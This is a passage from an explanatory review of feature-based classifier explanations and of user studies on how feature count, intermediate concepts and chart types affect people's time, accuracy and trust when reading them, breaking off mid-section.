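# Sparse and dense feature-based explanations of classifiers: how much human analysis each needs

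## What a feature-based explanation asks of its reader

A feature-based explanation of a classifier's decision lists features, each with a number for how much it contributed. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as comments into toxic or not toxic, or loan applicants into high or low risk. A feature is anything used to compute the decision, such as a column in a table, a word, a visual concept like "striped", or the output of one unit in a neural network. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define feature-based explanations for single decisions, as showing how much each input feature contributes to the output for a given data point. An explanation of a whole model can use the same format, listing the weights that apply to every input.

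People want such lists mostly because a classifier can be accurate for a bad reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which patches of each image had driven the decision, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice about the same images, so a second look may account for some of the change. The reader's task here was about as easy as it gets, because there was only one thing to notice and snow is easy to recognise.

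The patches came from LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which the same paper introduced. LIME treats the classifier as a black box that it can only query. To explain the classification of a comment, for example, LIME makes thousands of copies with random sets of words deleted and runs each copy through the classifier. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a small linear model, a sum of one number per word present, to the classifier's outputs on those copies. To keep the explanation short, LIME limits the model to K words. It first selects these words with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in most of their tests and to 6 in one test with crowd workers, and left the choice of K to later research.

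The features in a LIME explanation need not be the ones the classifier uses. A text classifier may use word embeddings, long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while LIME's explanation lists plain words. This makes the explanation readable, but it only approximates the classifier, sometimes poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not confined to any one patch.

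Researchers often use simulation to test whether a reader has understood an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, regardless of the true answer. If the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the correct response is "wolf". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would alter it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes how some explanations give away the answer in forward simulation. LIME, for example, supplies a predicted probability along with its word list, and anyone who copies that number will score very well without understanding the explanation.

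### Few features in the model, few in the decision

"Sparse" can describe a model or a single decision. A sparse model uses few features, as a linear model does when most of its coefficients are zero. A decision is sparse when a few features are enough to determine it, even if the model uses many, so a dense model can make sparse decisions. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure the sparsity of decisions with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV).

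SEV counts how many of a case's features have to switch to or from reference values before the classifier's decision changes. The reference values are typical ones, such as the population's mean or median for each feature. SEV− starts from the real case and moves features to their reference values until the decision flips. SEV+ starts from the reference values and moves features to the real case's values until the classifier makes the same decision as it did for the real case.

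In the paper's example, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, has a high school education and wants more than $10,000. The reference applicant, whom the model rates as low risk, has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and wants $5,000 to $10,000. Changing only the reference applicant's loan to the larger amount makes the rating high risk, so SEV+ is 1. Changing the real applicant's rating to low risk takes at least two changes, the smaller loan and either the mortgage or the degree, so SEV− is 2.

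On the German Credit dataset, Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier that used up to all 20 features. Average SEV+ was between 1.00 and 1.10, and average SEV− between 1.58 and 1.74. On an income-prediction dataset, a logistic regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95, while logistic regressions trained for low SEV had no zero coefficients and averaged exactly 1.00. So sparse decisions do not require a sparse model. SEV can be higher (SEV− averaged about 4 on one home-credit dataset), and it depends on the choice of reference. An SEV explanation, such as that the loan amount alone would make a typical applicant high risk, is useful to the applicant but gives a reader little help in predicting the model's decision about someone else.

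The reader's work also depends on how much material comes with each feature. Five features can be five words, or five entries that each need a page of examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (whole example cases), since a prototype can hold far more information than a feature. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, raise the same difficulty because those features have no names and the reader may need examples to interpret them. An explanation can therefore be dense because many features contribute to the decision, or because it reports much more material per decision.

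A truncated explanation shows only the top few features of a dense explanation. It looks exactly like a sparse explanation on a screen, but the features it omits, which would have no weight in a sparse explanation, have weight that the reader cannot see.

### A comment with six words that count

In an invented example, a toxicity classifier adds up word weights and labels a comment toxic when the sum is above 0. The comment is, "Sorry, you never sent the stupid form, please resend it, thanks." Six words have non-zero weights, listed here from largest to smallest, ignoring sign:

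| Word | Weight | Share of total weight | Sum so far | Decision on the sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | +2.0 | 31.7% | +2.0 | toxic |
| thanks | −1.5 | 23.8% | +0.5 | toxic |
| please | −0.9 | 14.3% | −0.4 | not toxic |
| sorry | −0.9 | 14.3% | −1.3 | not toxic |
| you | +0.5 | 7.9% | −0.8 | not toxic |
| never | +0.5 | 7.9% | −0.3 | not toxic |

The full sum is −0.3, so the classifier labels the comment not toxic. A reader who sees only the two largest weights gets +0.5 and will predict "toxic", even though both weights and the addition are correct. Showing three words happens to give the classifier's label, while showing four gives −1.3, more than four times as far from the threshold as the real score. LIME with K set to 2 differs slightly from this truncation because it refits the two remaining weights, which can then include part of what the dropped words contributed. Whether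 that is enough to give the classifier's label depends on the case.

The simplest measure of sparsity is the count of non-zero features, which is 6 here. The count does not distinguish six equal weights from one huge weight and five tiny ones, so many researchers use entropy instead. Bhatt and colleagues first turn each weight $w_i$ into a share of the total absolute weight,

$$p_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

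and then define the complexity of the explanation as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is zero when one feature holds all the weight and largest when every feature holds the same weight. In the example, the absolute weights add up to 6.3 and the entropy is about 2.40 bits, against a maximum of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ for six features. (Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which makes it 1.66 out of 1.79.) Since $2^{2.40}$ is about 5.3, the weight is as spread out as it would be over 5.3 equally weighted words. The explanation is therefore nearly as dense as a six-word explanation can be, even though the +2.0 looks dominant in the table.

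The truncated version has 2 features and an entropy of 0.99 bits, a large improvement on both measures, but it leads to the wrong decision. A low complexity score is therefore of little use without a measure of faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Bhatt and colleagues also measure faithfulness, by setting random subsets of features to a baseline value and correlating the change in the model's output with the sum of the weights that the explanation gave to those features.

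Other measures give different counts for the same comment. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) surveys several, including effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that keeps the loss within a tolerance. If the tolerance is that the decision stays the same, and dropped words count as absent, the example needs three features. SEV−, with an empty comment as the reference, gives one, because deleting "thanks" alone brings the sum to +1.2 and flips the label. Deleting "please" or "sorry" alone also flips it. The count for this decision is therefore six, three or one, each correct under its own measure, which is a reason to name the measure used. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, reports effective complexity, entropy and the share of features above a threshold side by side. Research on malware classifiers has also used the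 "mass around zero", roughly the share of features with weights close to zero.

Neither the count nor the entropy measures how hard a feature is to understand. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) justifies entropy on the ground that people can process only so much information at once, and Bhatt and colleagues give the same reason. That seems a reasonable motive, but the formula includes nothing about people. Replacing the word "stupid" in the table with "unit 417" would leave both scores unchanged.

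### Decoding, combining and checking

It helps to split the reader's work into decoding, combining and checking. These labels are this reference's own bookkeeping and not a published scale.

Decoding is finding out what each feature means. This takes no effort for the words in the toxicity example. It takes more for the security alert data that Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used to train a classifier in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. Security analysts at Tallinn University of Technology picked five features as the key ones for judging an alert. One of them, SignatureMatchesPerDay, is the average number of times per day that a detection rule has fired, but it is also 0 when the rule first fired less than 24 hours ago. An outsider who reads a zero as "this rule hardly ever fires" could be wrong, because a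 rule that has just started firing may be firing often. An analyst who works with these alerts every day can read the five features at a glance, but most other people would have to look up each one.

Combining means that the reader adds the features up into a prediction. With six features, the reader can manage on paper, adding six signed numbers and comparing the total with a threshold. The work grows with the number of features. It also gets harder when features interact, or when the display uses coloured shading instead of numbers and the reader has to judge by eye whether two pale reds outweigh one dark blue.

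Of published work, the closest to this split between decoding and combining is a set of hypotheses in Doshi-Velez and Kim about what makes explanations differ. They call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and ask what form the chunks take, how many there are, and how they combine. The first question concerns decoding, and the other two concern combining. They also suspect that expertise changes the preferred size, so that a specialist may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more opaque one. Later experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave some support to treating the kinds of complexity separately, since newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did.

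Checking an explanation means testing whether it is true. In the toxicity example there is nothing to check, because the list of weights is the classifier. LIME's list is an estimate, and the only way to test it is to change the input and run the classifier again, which someone given the list usually cannot do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users receive explanations whose correctness they cannot verify. They also cannot judge correctness by how well an explanation reads. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness because a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model.

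One partial check is to run LIME twice on the same input. The random deletions differ between runs, so the lists can differ too. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because copies closer to the input get more weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues against overlooking the uncertainty that sampling introduces. The second view seems the safer default for a reader who sees only one run. But even two identical lists would show only that the method is stable, because a linear fit can be wrong in the same way on both runs.

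Using fewer features in an explanation reliably reduces the work of combining them. It may not reduce the work of figuring out what the features mean, if the remaining ones are obscure. It can also make the explanation harder to check, because readers cannot test the effect of a feature that was left out.

### How studies measure the effort

Time is the most direct measure of how much analysis an explanation needs. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no machine learning background to read ten explanations of ten words each and mark the words a classifier should not rely on. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and three rounds of deletions produced a classifier that generalised much better. But a short time alone doesn't show that an explanation is clear, because readers may also finish quickly when they have given up.

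Studies usually report people's accuracy, often on a simulation test, and many also ask how confident people are. Some add a workload questionnaire. The best known is the NASA-TLX, in which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure, frustration and similar qualities. These measures can disagree because accuracy reflects what a person did, confidence reflects what they believe about it, and workload ratings reflect how the task felt.

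Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would label a time-series plot as Class A or Class B, based on a highlighted stretch of the plot. Each person had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The researchers had built the data and the classifier themselves, so they knew which stretch decided the label and could set the highlight's overlap with it at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the result for 85% was unclear. Even at 100% overlap, only some people predicted well above chance.

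Some people who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, they would have concluded that these people understood the AI. People's self-ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and deserve some caution, but the second is a problem for any study that relies on questionnaires. Self-ratings seem to be least informative when the explanation is flawed, and readers have no good way of telling when it is.

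An explanation can also give people more to read without making the task feel like more work. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg-cooking machine, starting from an AI system's recommendation. Adding an explanation, whether as a bar chart, a list of rules or a text, raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts people needed, without increasing reported task load. Perhaps making fewer attempts offset the extra reading, but the study does not isolate that effect. Adjusting a machine with feedback after every attempt also differs from predicting a classifier's output, where a reader may get only one attempt and so have none to save.

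## Predicting a price model from two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in a regression model that predicts apartment prices. The result is also relevant to classifiers, because a linear classifier like the one in the toxicity example computes the same kind of weighted sum and then compares it with a threshold, so the reader has to do the same adding. With prices, researchers can also measure how far off a guess is, whereas a guessed label is only right or wrong. But a rough sum is often enough to get a label right, so extra features might interfere less with guessing a classifier's output. The researchers list classification among the tasks where the results could differ.

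The simpler model used two features, with weights that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded to make them readable:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The other model kept these three numbers and added six more weights, for bedrooms, total rooms, maintenance fee, time on the market, distance from the subway, and distance from a school. It priced the same apartment at $957,560. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both models' predictions appeared as $1.0 million. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed, so everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied.

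Some people saw a model that used two features, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only which features went into a box labelled "model". Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

The researchers ran four experiments with US crowd workers, and nobody took part in more than one:

| Experiment | Participants | Design |
|---|---|---|
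| New York prices | 1,250 | The four presentations, plus a group with no model |
| US-level prices | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten |
| Advice | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model |
| Outlier message | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the people got a warning about odd apartments |

In the New York experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

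Before collecting the data, the researchers registered three hypotheses. They expected people with two visible weights to be best at guessing the model's output and to follow its advice more closely than people with eight hidden weights. The third hypothesis was that the presentations would differ in how well people caught large mistakes. It did not specify a direction, although the researchers expected visible weights to help.

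### Guessing what the model will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ten typical apartments at New York prices:

| Model people saw | Error in guessing the model's output | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
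| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The simulation hypothesis held. When the weights were visible, people shown two features had about half the error of people shown eight. When the weights were hidden, the gap was much smaller, at $33,000. In the US-level experiment, the errors with visible weights were $12,000 for two features and $26,000 for eight, almost the same ratio as in the first experiment.

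Showing people the weights reduced their error by $74,000 when there were two weights and increased it by $22,000 when there were eight. People who saw all eight weights could have computed the model's output exactly, yet they did worse than people who had only the practice examples. The researchers later added an analysis, which confirmed that the group with eight visible weights did worse than the other three groups combined in both experiments. This analysis did not compare that group with the eight-hidden-weights group alone, so the $22,000 increase is less certain than the overall pattern.

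Someone who did the arithmetic exactly would have been off by no more than about $27,000 on average, because of rounding. The actual average error was $132,000, which suggests that many people looked at the numbers and then moved the slider to a plausible price without doing the calculation, even with only two weights to add up.

The people with eight weights could also have ignored six of them. The paper's table of unrounded predictions shows that, on the ten typical apartments, predictions from bathrooms and square footage alone differ from the eight-feature model's by at most $76,000, and by about $32,000 on average. A truncated explanation would probably have served these readers better than the full one. This is partly because the researchers left out any apartment where the other six features changed the rounded price. In the toxicity example, by contrast, the omitted words reversed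 the decision. The experiment therefore measures the burden of reading features that hardly matter, but doesn't test the effect of omitting important ones.

### Following the advice

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. Estimates from people with two visible weights differed from the model's prediction by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people with eight hidden weights, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.5). There was no difference in the US-level experiment either.

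Distance from the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of following advice, because someone may have had a similar price in mind all along. The advice experiment dealt with this by asking for an estimate $u_1$ before people saw the model's prediction $m$, and another estimate $u_2$ afterwards. Weight of advice is then

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

which is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. By this measure too, people with two visible weights and people with eight hidden ones did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). The appendix in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separates the effect of feature count from that of visible weights, and feature count had no detectable effect on either measure in any of these three experiments.

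People would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. On the ten typical apartments, the two-feature model's average error was about $178,000, based on its unrounded predictions, while people using a model were off by at least $232,000 on average, whichever presentation they saw. They still did far better than people with no model. The presentation changed their average error by at most $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

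In the New York experiment, people who used the two-feature model with visible weights said they were more confident in the model than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates showed no sign of this greater confidence, and the difference in confidence was not significant at US-level prices.

The choice of features may have made people trust both models less. People with the two-feature model could see six features that it didn't use. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for total rooms, which corrects for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms but looks like a mistake to anyone who expects more rooms to mean a higher price.

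### Catching a large mistake

Each test ended with two odd apartments for which adding $350,000 per bathroom made the prediction far too high. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million. It had no true selling price, but anyone who noticed the layout should have estimated well below the model's prediction.

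People with two visible weights estimated the invented apartment's price at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price. The averages for the other three groups were between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Overall, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003), and the US-level experiment repeated this result. On the real apartment, the groups did not differ reliably in their distance from the model's prediction. But people who saw the weights were further from the actual selling price than people who did not, and people with no model came closest.

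Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload was responsible, because the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. They mean overload of visual attention, not of working memory. They also suspect anchoring, in which a number already in view pulls a later estimate towards it. In these two experiments, people's guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen while they estimated the price, so those who could simulate the model well had a figure near $1.5 million in front of them. People with hidden weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout.

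The advice experiment fits this account. People in it had already priced every apartment themselves, and the estimate on the screen was their own. Those who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not.

The outlier-message experiment tested the account more directly. It used only the two-feature model and removed that anchor by dropping the step in which people guessed the model's output. The apartments included the invented one and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the people saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Without the message, people with visible weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people with hidden weights did (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the message, both groups gave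 prices further below the model's, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

This supports the idea that people were missing the odd layout, but it doesn't establish why. The message told people what to do as well as where to look, so it might have lowered their estimates whatever had kept them high. The researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. If overload were the only cause, people who saw eight weights should have done worst, but those who saw two stayed closest to the model's price on the invented apartment. Anchoring could explain that in the first two experiments. But the effect persisted without the anchor when people saw only two weights, which is not much information to process. Another possible explanation is that people find a price more convincing when it is broken down into reasonable-looking parts.

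It is also unclear whether the number of features affects how well people catch mistakes. The researchers judged that it had no strong effect, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the outlier-message experiment. However, their appendix analyses for the invented apartment were mixed, with p-values for feature count of 0.29 at New York prices, 0.045 at US-level prices and 0.001 in the advice experiment. These tests do not show the direction of any effect.

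### Picking the better of two models

A later experiment on rental prices found no sign that feature count mattered. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowd workers to compare pairs of models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, workers saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with bar charts of each model's most important features, and chose which model would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers scored both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the correct choice.

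Each person made ten choices, and the number of features in the charts varied from 1 to 19 across them. Some groups saw the weights of a linear model, either lasso or ridge, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Others saw charts made with SHAP, which gives each feature a share of a black-box model's prediction. A control group saw random importance scores. Dinu and colleagues also compared "dense" and "sparse" conditions, but these words refer to their data (19 numeric features, or the same 19 plus eight more, mostly categories), not the length of the explanation.

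The experiment found no evidence that the number of features affected the chance of choosing correctly, but it could have missed a fairly large effect. In a logistic regression, the estimated effect was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each extra feature, adding 18 features would change a 50% chance of choosing correctly to about 75% at the upper limit of the interval and about 37% at the lower limit.

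People may also have paid little attention to the charts. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time with the random charts, 50.9% with ridge, 54.2% with lasso and 61.6% with SHAP, compared with 50% for guessing. With the larger set of features, they chose correctly 60.2% of the time even with the random charts. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who had no other basis for choosing picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against relying on it. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten examples with the larger set and five of the ten with the smaller one. If people chose this way, the number of bars would have made little difference.

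In some conditions there was also very little difference between the models to detect. With the 19 numeric features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440 on the New York test listings, and the lasso models' scores were almost as close together. The best result, 69.5% correct, came from SHAP charts with the larger feature set, where the gap between the models was widest (0.648 against 0.286).

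Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to guess a price model's output, which requires combining the features, so each extra weight adds a term to the sum. Dinu and colleagues asked people to choose between two models, which requires judging whether the features a model relies on make sense, and people can do that from the longest few bars in the chart. The first study varied how many features the model appeared to use, while the second varied how many of a model's features the chart showed, which is truncation. Neither study varied time pressure or the length of a written rule.

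So the results do not conflict, as Dinu and colleagues say themselves. They question whether ease of simulation is a good proxy for interpretability in general. The apartment experiments also give some reason to doubt this, since the people who were best at guessing the model's output also came closest to accepting $1.5 million as the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

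## Reading longer rules: time, accuracy and new terms

The features in the two price studies had familiar names, so readers mostly had to combine them. Lage and colleagues studied explanations that may require the reader to learn a new term first. These explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The reader finds the rule whose conditions match the case and reads off its conclusion. Some classifiers are decision sets, and a decision set can also approximate a more complex model, much as LIME's linear model does. Lage and colleagues wrote all the rules by hand, so they could change one kind of complexity at a time.

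The rules described imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one version the rules specified which foods an alien liked in various situations, and in the other, which drugs suited its symptoms. Every question had a new alien with its own rules. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods or drugs in each category.

### One rule set, written two ways

The rule set below is invented, but its odd definition of "windy" comes from an example in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of the same study.

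| With the new term | Without it |
|---|---|
| checking the news or coughing → windy | |
| windy and weekend → grains or spices | (checking the news or coughing) and weekend → grains or spices |
| windy and snowing → vegetables | (checking the news or coughing) and snowing → vegetables |
| laughing → dairy | laughing → dairy |

Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. With the new term, the reader finds "coughing" in the first line, remembers that coughing implies "windy", and looks for a line with "windy" and "weekend". Without the new term, the reader can find "coughing" and "weekend" in the same line. Either way the answer is grains or spices, and the dictionary lists a bagel as a grain.

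Each person did three tasks with such rules. In simulation, they chose foods that would satisfy the alien. In verification, they saw a recommendation, such as a bagel, and said whether it fitted the rules. The third task was a what-if question. If the alien were laughing instead of coughing, would the bagel still be right? (It would not, since the rules now call for dairy.)

### Which kinds of complexity took time

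Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each of the two settings. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each conclusion (2 or 5). The second varied the number of intermediate concepts like "windy" (1, 3 or 5), and whether they appeared in the rules by name or were written out each time. The third varied how often the same conditions appeared in different rules.

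They recruited 150 crowd workers for each experiment, 900 in total, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. After they removed people who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes over one question, 367 remained. The following estimates come from regressions on the response times for correct answers:

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
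|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Intermediate concepts added the most time. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, compared with eight or nine for going from two lines to ten. Repeated conditions had no significant effect in either setting. According to the paper's text, the effect of length was significant only for food, but the much smaller p-values in its table are for medicine, so the two settings are probably swapped in the text.

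The comparison between lines and concepts is a little unfair to the concepts. Readers could skip a line that didn't match the case, but the researchers designed the questions so that people had to work through every concept to reach the answer. Each extra concept therefore added a step of reasoning, while an extra line mostly added text to scan. This suggests that reading time depends more on how much of the text the reader has to use than on how much is on the screen.

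What-if questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, depending on the experiment, and people got them wrong more often. The extra time was at least as long as people took to read eight extra lines. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, perhaps because people worked out their own answer and then compared it with the recommendation.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but the participants had passed a test and could take as long as they needed, so complexity may still reduce accuracy under other conditions. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they asked for quick answers or set a time limit.

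People also rated how hard each explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. An extra line raised the rating by 0.05 and an extra concept by 0.18 (medicine) or 0.25 (food), so the ratings followed the response times fairly closely. The ratings may not be independent evidence, since crowd workers earn more per hour on tasks they finish quickly and may rate those tasks as easier for that reason.

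People in these experiments checked recommendations against rules that were true by definition, so they never had to check the rules themselves. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a clinical decision-support experiment in which people took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one. They did not take significantly longer when the explanation was wrong. They seem to have spent the extra seven seconds reading the explanation, with no sign that they questioned the wrong ones.

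### Does a new term make an explanation shorter?

Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower with named concepts and rated those explanations as harder to use. They had expected names to save time, since a name lets a rule refer to a long condition in one word.

Part of the reason is that each definition takes up its own line. The versions with names had one, three or five extra lines, an average of three. At about a second per line, these account for roughly three of the 8 to 13 seconds. This estimate is rough because the time per line comes from a different experiment. People may spend the rest of the time going back and forth between the definition and the rule that uses it. The researchers suggest that highlighting might help people find the right lines.

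Replacing several features with one new term shortens an explanation by feature count and may also lower the entropy of its weights. But the reader then has to decode the term, which these experiments suggest can take longer than reading the conditions it replaced.

However, the 2019 experiments tested names under conditions that were unfavorable to them. If a definition has $m$ words and the rules use it $k$ times, writing it out every time takes $mk$ words, while defining and using a one-word name takes $m + 1 + k$. "Checking the news or coughing" has five words, so naming it takes 8 words instead of 10 if it is used twice, and 16 instead of 50 if it is used ten times. In the experiments, each named concept appeared only twice, and the next question introduced a new alien with new definitions, so participants could not benefit later from terms they had learned. An analyst who sees the same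 term in hundreds of explanations has much more opportunity to benefit from learning it.

The names were also arbitrary, since nothing about coughing suggests wind. Most people would not need to decode a name like "fever" for a set of temperature readings. Lage and colleagues leave the effect of familiarity to later research. The alien setting also rules out any effect of plausibility. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) focus on plausibility in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, where they question the common assumption that the simpler of two rule-based models is the more interpretable one.

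### Bars, curves and reading time

Reading effort is harder to measure for a chart than for a list of rules, because a bar and a curve can each represent one feature but take different amounts of effort to read. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the effort for bars and curves on a single scale. Their models predict numbers such as house prices, not categories.

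COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, combines two familiar types of explanation. A sparse linear model gives each feature one multiplier, shown as a lollipop (a dot at the end of a line). A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the curves' heights at the case's values. COGAM keeps curves for some features, uses lollipops for others and drops the rest.

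To estimate how hard a chart is to read, Abdul and colleagues split each curve into sections wherever it changes direction, so a curve that rises and then falls has two. The estimated load is then

$$\text{load} \propto V + \alpha L + \beta B,$$

where $V$ is the total number of curve sections, $L$ the number of graphs with a straight line and $B$ the number of lollipops. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the costs of a straight-line graph and a lollipop relative to a curve section.

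To set the constants, the researchers timed each person memorising one of 27 charts, which had 4, 8 or 12 features. Of 1,318 people who attempted the survey, 305 passed a chart-reading test. In a regression on the logarithm of reading time, each curve section added 0.039, each straight-line graph 0.071 and each lollipop 0.048. If the logarithm is natural, these are increases in reading time of about 4%, 7% and 5%. The curves had about 3.4 sections each, so a whole curve added about 14%, nearly as much as three lollipops.

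The regression explained only 34% of the variation in log reading time, even with age and memory performance included. It also gives little support to counting sections. Before Abdul and colleagues merged the counts of curves and sections, an extra curve was associated with much longer reading times, but an extra section, for the same number of curves, was associated with slightly shorter ones. The two effects are hard to separate because charts with more curves also had more sections. The paper also misstates a constant. It gives $\beta$ as 0.686, which is the weight of a lollipop relative to a straight-line graph. The formula requires the weight relative to a curve section, which should be about 1.2.

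COGAM then searches for models with different loads. It removes the least informative features first, straightens relationships that are already close to linear, and smooths the remaining curves. The researchers compared load with accuracy on four datasets. On two of them, including Boston house prices, some mixed models matched the full GAM's accuracy and the sparse linear model's low load. On a third, lower load meant lower accuracy. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, but some mixed models had a lower load at similar accuracy because a few curves replaced several lollipops. The loss of accuracy from simplifying an explanation therefore depends on the data, and a designer has to measure it in each case.

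Abdul and colleagues chose a favourable case for their main user study. Their mixed model for Boston house prices was almost as accurate as the GAM and imposed almost as little cognitive load as the sparse model. They report 398 participants, although their group sizes add up to 381. Participants read the sparse and mixed charts faster than the GAM's (p = 0.004) and redrew them more accurately from memory. Participants' ratings of their mental effort did not differ between the three models.

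The order changed when people could look at the chart again and had to say how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another. The GAM gave the smallest errors, followed by the mixed model and then the sparse model (p < 0.0001). Readers can compare the heights of two points on a curve, but they have to multiply when using a lollipop, and one participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The GAM chart took longest to read but made these questions easier to answer, so whether the extra reading time is worthwhile depends on how many questions the reader has.

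### Simulated readers, then real ones

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage and others found signs that people favour different kinds of simplicity on different datasets. Testing every kind of explanation on every task would take many participants, so in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues first tried explanations on simulated readers and then tested the most promising comparisons with people.

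The study compared four types of explanation, each a list of weights. The sparse type had exactly two non-zero weights. The faithful type matched the model as closely as possible, with no limit on the number of weights. The robust type gave the same weights for every case. The fourth type was both sparse and robust.

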